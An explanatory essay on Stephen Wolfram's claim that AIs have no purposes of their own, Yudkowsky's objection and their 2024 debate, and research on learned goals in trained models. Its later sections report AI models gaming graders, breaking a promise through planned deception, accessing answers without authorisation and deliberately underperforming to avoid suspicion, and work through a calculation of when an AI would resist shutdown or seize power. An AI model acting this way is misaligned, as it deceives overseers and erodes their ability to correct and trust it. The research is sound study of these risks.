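# Stephen Wolfram's argument that AIs have no purposes of their own and humans supply the goals

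## Wolfram's argument that goals must come from outside the machine

Stephen Wolfram is a physicist who founded the software company Wolfram Research, best known for Mathematica, a program for doing mathematics released in 1988, and Wolfram|Alpha, a website that computes answers to questions typed in plain English. Since the early 1980s he has also studied what very simple programs do when they run for a long time, and that work led him to his view of artificial intelligence. He argues that machines may come to think as well as people but have no purposes of their own, or at least none that people would recognise, so people will go on supplying the goals. He has used this argument against the common fears that AI will leave humans with nothing to do and that it will wipe them out.

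Wolfram (2023) gave the argument its fullest form in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, an essay published on 15 March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His publishing house, Wolfram Media, has since announced an ebook of the same title (2026), due "Summer 2026", though his company's website has listed it as "Coming Soon".

ChatGPT is a neural net, a large web of simple connected elements. Its makers trained it by adjusting the strengths of the connections until its output resembled the human writing on billions of web pages. Wolfram points out that the same net would produce text without any training, but the text would mean nothing to anyone. Training on human writing made the output useful, though someone still had to type a prompt to get an essay. Wolfram argues more generally that an AI can work towards a defined goal automatically, but that defining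 a goal humans would find meaningful takes something beyond the raw computational system.

Wolfram thinks every possible machine, not only the chatbots of 2023, must get its goals from outside. His reasons come from his work on simple programs.

### Computations without shortcuts

The programs he has studied most are cellular automata. The simplest kind consists of a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), and a rule that sets each cell's next colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

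Under rule 254 a cell turns black if it or either neighbour was black. Under rule 30 the new cell is left XOR (centre OR right). In words, consider two conditions: that the left neighbour was black, and that the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. The cell turns black if exactly one of them holds. Here is what the two rules produce from a single black cell:

| Step | Rule 254 | Black cells | Rule 30 | Black cells |
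|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 3 | 111 | 3 |
| 2 | 11111 | 5 | 11001 | 3 |
| 3 | 1111111 | 7 | 1101111 | 6 |
| 4 | 111111111 | 9 | 110010001 | 4 |
| 5 | 11111111111 | 11 | 11011110111 | 9 |

Rule 254 gives a single block of 2n + 1 black cells after n steps, so anyone can work out, without running the steps, that the block will have 2,000,001 cells after a million of them. The counts for rule 30 go 1, 3, 3, 6, 4, 9, and the pattern gets more ragged as it grows.

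*Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offered money for answers to three questions about the centre column of the Rule 30 pattern. At the time, nobody had a shortcut for computing the column. Running the rule had shown that the column does not settle into a repeating cycle within the first billion steps, but nobody had proved that it never does. The question most relevant to shortcuts, as listed in Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*, is whether finding the nth cell of the column takes work at least proportional to n. Running the rule from the start takes on the order of n² cell updates, so even a "yes" would not rule out a faster method. Wolfram does not appear to have announced a winner. The evidence that this standard example of a process without a shortcut really has none is therefore people's failure to find one, which is weaker than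 a proof.

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible when the only way to learn its outcome is to run every step. Some features of an irreducible process can still be predicted. In rule 30, the leftmost cell of each new row forms below a white cell that has a white cell to its left and a black cell to its right, so it is always black. Similar reasoning shows that every row from step 2 onward begins black, black, white, and that the fourth cell alternates, starting with white at step 2. The fourth cell is therefore white at step one million, which we can work out without running the rule. Wolfram calls such a predictable feature a pocket of reducibility. He holds that every irreducible process contains infinitely many of them, and that science and technology advance by finding them.

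Wolfram explains why shortcuts are scarce with his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple can do equally sophisticated computations. In *Computation and the Future of the Human Condition*, Wolfram (2010) argues that to predict a system, one has to out-compute it. Astronomers can do this for an idealised planet because a short calculation gives its position at any date without tracing the orbit. But if a system is already computing at the same level as its observers' brains and computers, they can only simulate it step by step or wait.

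### The premises and how firm each one is

With these ideas in hand, the argument of the 2023 essay comes to something like this:

1. Possible computations are unlimited.
2. Human minds are not special in computing power (this follows from the Principle of Computational Equivalence).
3. A running system only follows its rules, and the rules contain nothing about which direction is worthwhile.
4. Human goals come from a "web of history", biological and cultural, and one must belong to that history in order to share in it.
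5. However much people automate, there remains a frontier of things not yet automated, where no theory yields the right answer and someone must choose.
6. Therefore goals for AIs have to come from outside the AIs, and the goals that matter to humans have to come from humans.

It is a theorem, or close to one, that possible computations are unlimited. There are infinitely many programs, and there is no limit to what they can achieve. Wolfram's own example is that for any number of steps, some Turing machine (the idealised computer of mathematical theory) will run for longer than that before it halts. The mathematics does not establish whether anyone has a reason to run all these programs. Wolfram sees this gap and raises the possibility that people might simply not care about future innovations. He replies that society and nature are irreducible too, so something the existing automation does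 not cover will eventually affect something people care about, if only their own survival. For instance, once engineers had joined people and computers in one automated network, the job might have looked finished, but then computer security became a problem. This forecast is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorem about Turing machines.

The Principle of Computational Equivalence is an unproven thesis, though there is some evidence for it. It predicts that very simple systems will turn out to be universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation given the right starting state, and mathematicians have proved this for one of the 256 elementary rules and for a tiny Turing machine. These few cases do not establish a claim about nearly all systems. The equivalence Wolfram has in mind concerns what a system can compute in principle. Two systems may be equivalent even if one needs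 a billion years for what the other finishes in a second, so the principle does not imply that humans and AIs will be evenly matched in practice.

Wolfram uses the idea that sophisticated computation is everywhere, including in the weather, mostly to rule out explanations of what makes people unique. He writes that a little randomness is enough for originality and that machine learning already reproduces human judgement in many fields, so he doesn't argue, as others have, that computers could never be creative, show judgement or have common sense. He concludes that whatever sets people apart must lie in the particulars of their history.

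The third premise is closer to a definition. Any computational system, once someone starts it, does what its rules make it do. Rule 30 illustrates how a purpose comes from outside the system. Mathematica has used it for decades to generate random numbers, but Wolfram did not design it for that. He came across the rule and later noticed a use for it, which did not change the rule itself. The purpose belonged to the people who needed random numbers, and nobody could have discovered it by inspecting the rule.

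But the third premise is just as true of brains. A brain follows the laws of physics and chemistry, and one could study them for a long time without learning that anything is worth doing. Wolfram accepts this, and his view that brains are equivalent to other computing systems commits him to it. So the third premise cannot separate humans from machines, and his argument has to rely on the web of history to do so.

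Wolfram makes two claims about that web. The first, that human goals are the product of evolution and culture, is empirical, and few people would dispute it. The second, that the only way to take part in this history is to be part of it, is little more than a tautology. Whether an outside origin sets an AI's goals apart from a person's depends on what training does to an AI, which the third premise doesn't help us determine.

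Wolfram grants that people might automate everything they care about at a given moment. But he argues that they cannot automate the choice of what to pursue next, because there are infinitely many paths through the computational universe (his name for the set of all possible programs) and no computer will ever explore them all. He applies the same reasoning to the ethics of AI, where many sets of principles are possible and no theory picks one out. AIs told to imitate what people do would copy the bad things too, and if they were told to follow what people aspire to, someone would still have to decide whose aspirations to use. He concludes that somebody has to write what he calls an "AI constitution".

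The thesis that no facts settle what one ought to want is respectable and usually traced to David Hume, though philosophers who believe in objective moral truths reject it. Even if it is right, Wolfram's argument shows only that a choice is needed, not that a human must make it or will be in a position to. Where there is no right answer, a coin flip can settle the matter, and so can a program that favors long outputs. Wolfram words this carefully, writing that "something—or someone" will have to choose, and that humans get to define what happens "if we humans are involved".

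Wolfram comes closest to stating his conclusion when he writes that the one thing left that humans can do and AIs cannot, "almost by definition", is to define what *we* would consider goals. On a narrow reading this is safe, because what humans consider a goal is a fact about humans, and a machine cannot decide it for them. On a wide reading it means that an AI has no direction except the one a person gives it. No definition could establish that, because it is a claim about how particular machines behave. The narrow reading could be true even of an AI that steered persistently towards something no human would call a goal.

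### What Wolfram concedes

In his 2023 essay, Wolfram writes that as long as AIs are purely digital things running on computers, they will have to "get their goals from outside", "at least as far as we're concerned". This is more hedged than saying that AIs lack "intrinsic purposes", as people sometimes sum up his position. He then describes two kinds of machine to which the claim would not apply.

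In Wolfram's view, emulating a brain would not be enough to make an "artificial human", because taking part in human history also involves moving about in the world and being mortal. If engineers reproduced all of that, however, the result would by definition show every feature of a human being, including goals. A machine could therefore have human-like goals in principle, but it would have to live something like a human life.

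The other is a future "civilization of AIs", which Wolfram has no doubt will come and which would have its own web of history. By then, he thinks, people could no longer describe its activity in terms of goals they recognise. The AIs would be like the weather, in which people can tell that computation is happening but can speak of purposes only by treating it as a person. Wolfram concedes a lot here, because such AIs would act unpredictably and on a large scale without waiting for a human to give them something to do. The word "goal" would not fit their behaviour because human concepts did not reach that far, but that distinction might matter little to people harmed by what the AIs did.

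Wolfram also makes a prediction that fits poorly with the rest of his argument. He expects that computers will one day emulate the essentials of a human brain, producing what he calls "disembodied human souls". What such a soul does might make no sense to people today, but it would make sense to the soul within its own framework, and he describes the soul as intrinsically defining its own future. The soul would be purely digital, though Wolfram would presumably say that it inherits its share of human history from the brain it copies. In that case, whether a machine can have its own purposes depends on how much human history it has, not on whether it is digital, and by his own description ChatGPT has billions of pages of that history.

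He develops that thought in the section on whether things will end badly. Insofar as AIs inherit human attributes, they may inherit a "drive to win" that evolution bred into people, "perhaps also against us", and he hopes an AI constitution would help to break the connection. Such a drive would come from outside the machine because humans are its source, even though no human stated it as an instruction. "Outside" therefore covers two different things in the essay, the goal someone types into a prompt and whatever a system absorbs from its training data.

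Supplying the goal also doesn't give people control over the result. Irreducibility rules out any guarantee that a system making full use of computation will never do something bad, because nobody can work out all the consequences of its rules in advance. Wolfram compares setting an AI on a path to setting a person on one, since in both cases you have to wait and see what happens. He also allows that AIs may influence people. They already recommend what people read and watch, and with direct connections to the brain, people might become "puppets of the AI" while feeling that they had decided for themselves.

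### Earlier and later versions

The scientific half of the argument dates from Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), a study of simple programs that put forward the Principle of Computational Equivalence. Wolfram had developed the half about purpose by June 2010, when he gave the talk *Computation and the Future of the Human Condition* at Harvard. In the talk, he asked how one could tell whether a thing has a purpose and tried several tests.

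One test Wolfram considered was whether a thing contains only what its supposed purpose requires. Most human technology fails this test because engineers build on old designs and keep features that are no longer needed, and living organisms fail it for a similar reason. Apparent signals from space are not reliable evidence of purpose either. The radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi picked up strange sounds in the middle of the Atlantic and guessed that they came from Martians, but they came from the upper atmosphere. Wolfram also imagined a civilisation that moved stars into a triangle to show its intelligence, but acknowledged that gravity alone can produce triangular arrangements. He concluded that purpose exists only relative to a thread of history. He said engineers could search the computational universe more or less at random for new technology, but probably not for new purposes.

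In the same talk, he wondered what software for cats would look like and supposed that cats using it might develop their own purposes from their different history and biology. That leaves room for goals that are not human. He sounded stricter six years later in *AI & The Future Of Civilization* (Wolfram, 2016), a conversation published by the website Edge, where he called goals "uniquely human" and said there is no path to automating their invention. This conversation is also the most likely source of the "intrinsic purposes" label, because he remarked that a box on a desk that thinks as well as any brain would still lack, "intrinsically", the goals and purposes "that we have". The label omits "that we have", which limits the claim to human goals. He gives a shorter version of the argument in Scientific American's *A World Run with Code*, writing that almost everything will be open to automation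 except the question of what we want to do.

AI systems have become far more capable and independent since the essay, but Wolfram's answers to questions on his livestreams show that his view of goals has changed little. In November 2025 he said that attributing purpose to anything other than humans is "at best, a very messy concept". One can explain a cat's pounce by the wiring of its brain or, much more briefly, by its wish to eat the mouse, but he did not think the shorter explanation settled which things really have purposes. He also repeated his comparison between trained and untrained nets, saying that if the connection strengths in a modern AI were scrambled, its computation would be just as sophisticated but incomprehensible to people.

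Wolfram returned to the frontier premise in *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM March 6 2026 Transcript* (2026). He said that AIs will not decide what all the podcasts are about, because someone first has to think that people will care about a subject, and there is no right answer about which way humans want to go. He called such choices "in some sense, arbitrary". The example is weaker than he supposes, because a program could pick subjects by predicted audience, and people might well listen to the podcasts it produced. His best reply would be that a human had told the program to seek an audience, which shifts the argument from who chooses the subject to who chooses the goal.

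A month later a viewer asked whether an AI could get bored or curious. Wolfram answered that a computer is just following its operating system, though an AI that someone has set up to keep asking itself what to do next will keep doing things. In June 2026, discussing software that rewrites itself, he said that the critical thing is to define the fitness function, the measure of success that determines which changes the system keeps. This is his 2023 argument with the fitness function in place of the prompt.

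On the same occasion, Wolfram doubted that the threat of punishment could keep AIs in line as it does people, because an AI "just doesn't care if bad things happen to it". He said an AI might pay lip service to not wanting to be switched off, but people see it as a bag of bits. He presented this as people's current impression of AIs and gave no test for telling lip service from real concern.

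## Yudkowsky's objection and the 2024 debate

Wolfram discusses the fear of extinction in "So Will It End Badly?", a short section of his 2023 essay. He compares what AIs will "do to us" with what nature does to us. A storm only follows its rules, and he expects AIs to do the same once they have learned what they can from humans. People would live alongside AIs as they live alongside the weather. AIs would sometimes surprise them, perhaps with an equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age, and the best people could do would be to build a civilisation to which such things "don't fundamentally matter".

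The comparison isn't very comforting on its own, and Wolfram seems to know it. He writes that nature could wipe people out too, but he thinks it probably won't, accidents from space aside, because the natural world appears to be in some kind of equilibrium. But humans have had billions of years of evolution to adapt to nature, and AIs are new, so he needs a reason to think that AIs will also settle into an equilibrium.

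Wolfram considers the danger that an AI could improve itself until it becomes a single "apex intelligence" and dominates everything else. He argues from irreducibility that no program can be best at everything, because whatever achievement you specify, some other program exceeds it. He credits this result to metabiology, a young field that models evolution as a search through computer programs, and illustrates it with Turing machines: for any number of steps you name, some machine runs longer. He concludes that there will be an "ecosystem" of AIs with no single winner.

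Wolfram concedes that the ecosystem may be only the final outcome, and that in the meantime the tendency to centralise AI could make it less stable than a balanced ecosystem. He also accepts that the inherited "drive to win" and the lack of any guarantee of safety remain problems. He adds that legislators and judges patch human laws that turn out badly, but an AI that runs everything according to his proposed AI constitution has no way to "see that it's a bug". After these concessions, his case against extinction rests on the analogy with nature and the claim that no AI can prevail over all the others.

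### Yudkowsky's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his 2023 TED talk, he said he had worked since 2001 on how to shape a powerful artificial mind so that it does not kill everyone (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out their current view in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

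Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need the word "want". Someone playing against a strong chess program can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program does, but they can predict that they will lose. If they block one attack, the program finds another, whereas a hurricane that meets a sea wall doesn't search for a gap. The program differs from the weather because it reaches the same result from many starting points and despite obstacles, whether or not anyone calls that result its goal.

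The chess case is a serious problem for Wolfram's analogy between AIs and nature. Wolfram reasons that AIs will be like the weather because people won't be able to foresee what they do. But it is easy to foresee that the chess program will win, even though its individual moves are hard to predict. In Wolfram's terms, the program's victory is a pocket of reducibility. The program still wins even though it "only follows its rules", as Wolfram says every computation does.

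A system can steer towards a goal without being dangerous. A program that plays Pac-Man perfectly steers towards high scores but harms nobody, because its actions affect nothing outside the game. Yudkowsky is concerned about systems that can plan and act in the real world.

He then argues that developers can't choose where such a system steers. *Practically A Book Review*, an essay on one of Yudkowsky's earlier debates, traces his worry to a deep suspicion of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for good results. For example, they might program a chess AI to maximise a number in its memory, which they raise when it wins. During training, a program that aims at winning and a program that aims at a high number behave identically, so the training can't favour one over the other. They would behave differently only if the program became able to change the number directly.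 In the TED talk, Yudkowsky made a similar point about rating a system's answers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. He doesn't expect this to produce a mind that still wants good things in situations outside its training.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors only for passing on their genes. People developed tastes for sugar and sex, which used to help with that, and then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Chris Williamson, in *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, that AI systems are likewise "grown" rather than built, which makes them hard to understand and direct. Wolfram also traces human goals to biological history, so he can hardly object to the evolutionary half of the comparison. He could object that training is a much closer form of supervision than natural selection,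 because developers can inspect the results and try again. Settling that would take more than the analogy, perhaps experiments.

If training leaves a system with a goal that nobody chose, Yudkowsky expects that goal to be harmful, because very different goals are served by the same instrumental goals, meaning things worth pursuing because they help with something else. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to the goal, unless its designers take care to prevent this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and combined it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so that greater intelligence would not lead an AI to adopt kinder aims.

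One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI whose task is to copy a strawberry cell by cell. A commenter on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's account of the debate on the web forum LessWrong, explains how this harmless-sounding task could go wrong. It probably needs decades of new technology and a lot of expensive equipment, and a nuclear war during that time would ruin it. If the AI can take over the world in a way that makes success more certain than leaving people in charge, taking over is the better plan. The listener replied that it would surely be easier just to disable the nuclear weapons. The commenter answered that governments could repair the weapons or make new ones, so ruling out nuclear war for good would take about as much power as ruling the world.

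Whether an AI lets people switch it off can depend on how strong it is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI cares only about finishing its task. It has a 90% chance of finishing if people keep the ability to switch it off, and a 99% chance if it first takes that ability away. If it tries to take it away and fails, people shut it down. If the attempt works with probability q, trying gives the AI a 0.99q chance of finishing, which is better than 0.90 only if q is above about 91%. A weak AI would therefore cooperate and a strong enough one with the same goal would not, so good behaviour from the weak AI would be poor evidence of how the strong one would behave.

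The calculation relies heavily on the AI caring about nothing else. If it gave even modest weight to human lives, or to doing as people say, a gain of nine percentage points might not be worth it. The listener who wrote the LessWrong account already expects AI to kill everyone, but still can't see why almost every goal would make a system "go hard enough" to need all the resources it can get. The listener gives "design, but do not implement, a safe fusion reactor" as a goal for which someone still needs to make that argument. This seems to me the weakest step in Yudkowsky's case.

 

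If the step holds, an AI could kill people without being hostile to them. *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories*, another LessWrong post about the debate, gives the example of the oceans, which could absorb about 3 × 10²⁷ joules of waste heat. A system running a vast amount of machinery might use them this way, and everyone would die as the water boiled. Yudkowsky is so confident of the conclusion that he dislikes the phrase "AI risk". MIRI (2025) quotes his objection that nobody would talk of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth.

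### Four hours in November 2024

Wolfram and Yudkowsky debated this in a conversation of more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), released on 11 November 2024. According to the chapter list of MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), they reached the question of AI motivation after an hour and a half and the problem of specifying goals after nearly three hours. Before that they discussed consciousness, ethics, mathematical truth and quantum mechanics.

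*Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories* quotes parts of the first hour of the debate from an automatic transcript. Yudkowsky said that the universe "gets a little darker" whenever someone is shot or dies of old age. Wolfram answered, "Viscerally, I agree with you," but said he had a hard time with it "scientifically." He said that ethics is not a scientific field and that there is no abstract way to establish what ought to happen. He could imagine people who thought the planet mattered more than the humans on it and would get rid of the humans.

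Here Wolfram was applying the view from his essay that no theory picks out the right values. That view does little to weaken Yudkowsky's main claim, which is a prediction about what AIs will do. By Wolfram's own account, people define what they care about. Nearly all of them care about staying alive, and given that preference, whether AI will kill them is a factual question. A commenter under the post argues similarly that a government can take people's preferences as given and set policy without first solving ethics.

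*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, written by a listener, expresses the same frustration with a detour into physics. Wolfram suggested that an AI thinking a million times faster than a person might have a valid but alien conception of space. The listener was willing to accept this, but pointed out that people can still ask, in their own terms, whether the AI kills them.

This listener thought the conversation improved somewhere in the second hour, when Wolfram began to work out how small accidental quirks in machine learning could later lead to unwanted behaviour. He came to think that an AI will probably have at least one subgoal that nobody intended, then asked whether an arbitrary goal is, on average, lethal, which he doubted. According to the listener, Wolfram's intuition was that the range of possible goals is like the range of possible mollusc shells, each of which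 ends up with some role in its environment.

That is one listener's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of Wolfram's exact position. But other evidence fits it. MLST lists a chapter on "emergent goals" a little after the three-hour mark and one on changing AI goals and extinction about 25 minutes later. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a blog post from the day after the release, also says that the two men "find one another by the 4th hour", in the chapters on goals and risk. If the account is right, the dispute had changed considerably by then. Wolfram was considering AIs with directions that nobody had given them, which the wide reading of his argument rules out, and disagreeing with Yudkowsky about how dangerous those AIs would be.

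The shell example comes from *A New Kind of Science*, where Wolfram argued that a simple growth rule with a few adjustable numbers produces a wide range of shell shapes, nearly all of which occur in real molluscs. He took this as a sign that natural selection has less influence on the shapes than biologists suppose. If most possible shells are good enough for molluscs to survive, most possible goals might, by analogy, be acceptable too.

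But a shell is a poor model for a goal. An odd shell does not make a mollusc seek more of the seabed, and a mollusc that did so would soon be limited by food, predators and its own small brain. Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems that pursue their goals with great ability, for which those limits are much weaker. The analogy would help Wolfram if most goals were easy to satisfy, or if training rarely produced systems that pursue any goal very hard. He might also question the focus on "arbitrary" goals. Training on human writing doesn't pick goals at random, and the ones it produces may be close to human ones. That could be reassuring, although human goals include the drive to win, which Wolfram worries about.

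Many responses on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's ideas are familiar, criticized Wolfram for not reading the background material first. One commenter remembered Yudkowsky complaining that he was reporting a forest fire and Wolfram wanted to define fire first. Another was more impressed. Wolfram had said near the end that he couldn't process much of the discussion in real time, and this commenter gave a 20% chance that Wolfram would publicly oppose ambitious AI research within 18 months. That period ended in May 2026, and Wolfram does not appear to have done so.

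### Whether it matters that no program is best

The mathematical core of Wolfram's argument against an apex intelligence is sound for Turing machines, since one can always build a machine that counts to a bigger number before it halts. But the argument doesn't extend to "whatever achievement you specify", because some achievements have a limit. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw, so no program can beat one that plays perfectly.

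Even for halting times, the result depends on allowing ever larger machines. At any fixed size, some machine runs longest before halting. For Turing machines with two symbols and five internal states that start on a blank tape, an online collaboration proved in 2024 that the longest such run is 47,176,870 steps. Similarly, only finitely many programs fit on the computers that exist at any one time, so for any numerical score, at least one of them has the highest. Wolfram's theorem guarantees that a better program exists among all possible programs, but not that anyone has built it or is running it on hardware powerful enough to compete.

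An AI doesn't have to be the best possible program to overpower humans, just as a thousand is larger than ten even though there is no largest whole number. Humans have driven many species to extinction, though by Wolfram's own account they are nowhere near the limit of what computation can do.

Wolfram could give a better reply than the one in his essay. In the debate's first hour he rejected the idea of a "single index of smart", saying that he is good at some things and knows he is dumb at others. An AI that far exceeds people at mathematics might be mediocre at running a supply chain or deceiving a police force, and taking over the world would require all of these. Irreducibility would also make planning harder, because the AI couldn't simulate billions of opponents and the physical world faster than real time, and it might not get a second chance if a plan failed. Yudkowsky's own argument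 about instrumental goals implies that other AIs of similar strength, if there were any, would have reasons to stop it, because a rival that took all the resources would leave none for them.

This is a reasonable case against a quick and certain victory by one AI, but a weaker case that people will be safe. A planner doesn't need to predict everything, just as the hunters who wiped out the great auk didn't need to simulate each bird. An AI's skills can be uneven and still all be above the human level. And rivals that stopped one AI from becoming dominant would be protecting their own resources, which might not include anything people need.

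Natural ecosystems have no single winner, yet most of the species that ever lived are extinct. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, the podcaster Liron Shapira argued in June 2026 that "the equilibrium is lethal" even if developers manage to align superintelligent AIs, which is close to the reverse of Wolfram's hope. In *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of Cognitive Revolution, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz weighed the risks of one dominant AI against those of many. Wolfram also warns about centralised AI, but people would survive in an ecosystem of AIs only if enough of the AIs had goals that left room for them.

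## Whether trained AI systems form goals nobody gave them

If Wolfram did end the 2024 debate thinking that AIs will probably have subgoals nobody intended, it matters whether training produces them. Researchers have since run experiments on this, but the claim that "AIs have no goals of their own" is too vague to test. It can mean that whatever an AI aims at has a cause outside the AI, that an AI pursues only what people have told it to pursue, or that nobody has to respect an AI's aims when deciding what should be done. The first claim could be true even if the other two were false.

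One can test these claims without deciding whether an AI is conscious. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, call a system goal-directed if it can have or acquire goals and use its internal resources to reach them. This definition doesn't require much of a mind. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, yet it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on a reef to settle.

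### Where goals come from

In Wolfram's account, human goals have outside causes too. Nobody chooses to be born with a taste for sugar or into a culture that admires mathematicians. If having an outside cause meant a goal wasn't someone's own, people would have no goals of their own either.

Wolfram replies that people take part in the web of history and machines do not. But language models learn from the written record of that history. He could answer that reading about an experience is different from having it, since a model trained on every published account of bereavement has not lost anyone. That distinction is sensible, and it is a reason to expect an AI's goals to differ from human ones, but not to expect an AI to have no goals.

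Developers also now train AI systems on more than written text. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, and the results of its actions change it. Chai and Railton's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. It had a history of its own, consisting of the games it had played, although people had still given it the aim of winning. Chai and Railton agree that people set most of the goals of today's AI agents, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go. They add that agency doesn't require this, since humans and other natural agents change their final goals as well as their plans. Whether AI systems do anything similar is an empirical question.

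### Models that pursue the score

An outside goal, such as the instruction "collect the coin", can differ from the learned goal, which is whatever goal training produced. In one well-known case, developers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and the program learned to run right. As long as the coin stayed there, nobody could have told by watching whether the program had learned to collect the coin or just to run right.

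In newer systems the learned goal could be the score itself. During reinforcement learning an automated grader marks the model's output, and a model might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A program in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points, but it had no concept of a grader, so it hacked its reward without seeking it. A model could also seek reward without hacking it, for example by reporting its test results honestly because it expects a grader to catch a fake.

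Reward-hacking is easy to produce. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. Reward-seeking is harder to detect, because a model that aims to satisfy the grader and one that aims to do what the developers intended behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty about a chess program and the number in its memory.

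In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, changed what a model believed its grader preferred and checked whether its behaviour followed. They did this by training the model further on thousands of invented news articles, textbooks and company memos that treated the preferences as established fact, because a capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or suspect a test. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no example to copy.

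They did this to two copies of each model. One copy learned that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't).

A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points. Teaching the two preferences together matters because, in early trials with only one, models tended to infer that everybody else wanted the same thing. A shift towards comprehensions might then have been an attempt to please the user.

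To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it did less well with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that version's training rather than the measurement.

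They then applied the method to four successive versions of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, all from a single training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

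A preference for one coding style over another is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. They broke the promise at these rates:

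| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, the late version recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would fail it if the tests failed, and described its plan as "explicit deception". It then made the promise and broke it. The 87% is close to the rate at which the late version broke the promise before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour.

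This is good evidence of a learned goal in one model. It comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and OpenAI's safety training might have changed the result. The researchers also measured two open models before and after reinforcement learning that had taught them to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on a third open model, Olmo 3, which has published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. OpenAI presumably used far more reinforcement learning on o3, which might explain the difference, but nobody has shown this.

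Other companies' models show signs of similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a version of its model Claude Mythos that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When they suppressed it, the model's behaviour changed and its training score fell, which suggests that the representation contributed to both.

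### How an unrewarded trait spreads

Nobody has to reward a trait for it to become more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show this with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Treat a model's possible answers as a population. Each answer has a score s for some trait, and each training step multiplies the answer's probability by a factor ω. If the trait scores themselves stay fixed, the change in the average trait level is

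ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. In other words, a trait spreads if the answers that training makes more likely tend to have it.

Suppose a model answers questions that come with a hint from the user, and that training rewards only correct answers. In this invented example, one step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.5 and of every wrong answer by 0.5:

| Answer | Before | After |
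|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the hint | 40% | 60% |
| Correct, disagrees with it | 10% | 15% |
| Wrong, agrees with the hint | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong, disagrees with it | 30% | 15% |

The share of correct answers rises from 50% to 75%, as the developers wanted. The share of answers that agree with the user also rises, from 60% to 70%, although the reward was not based on agreement.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic in much this way, varying how often the hints were right. In a later test, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is more reliable than guessing, so a model that is poor at arithmetic does better by following it.

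Yudkowsky's comparison between training and evolution looks stronger after this, since the same equation covers both. But the equation holds for any process that makes some members of a population more common and others less so, and it can't be used to predict which traits will go along with success. Also, a habit of agreeing with users is not yet a goal.

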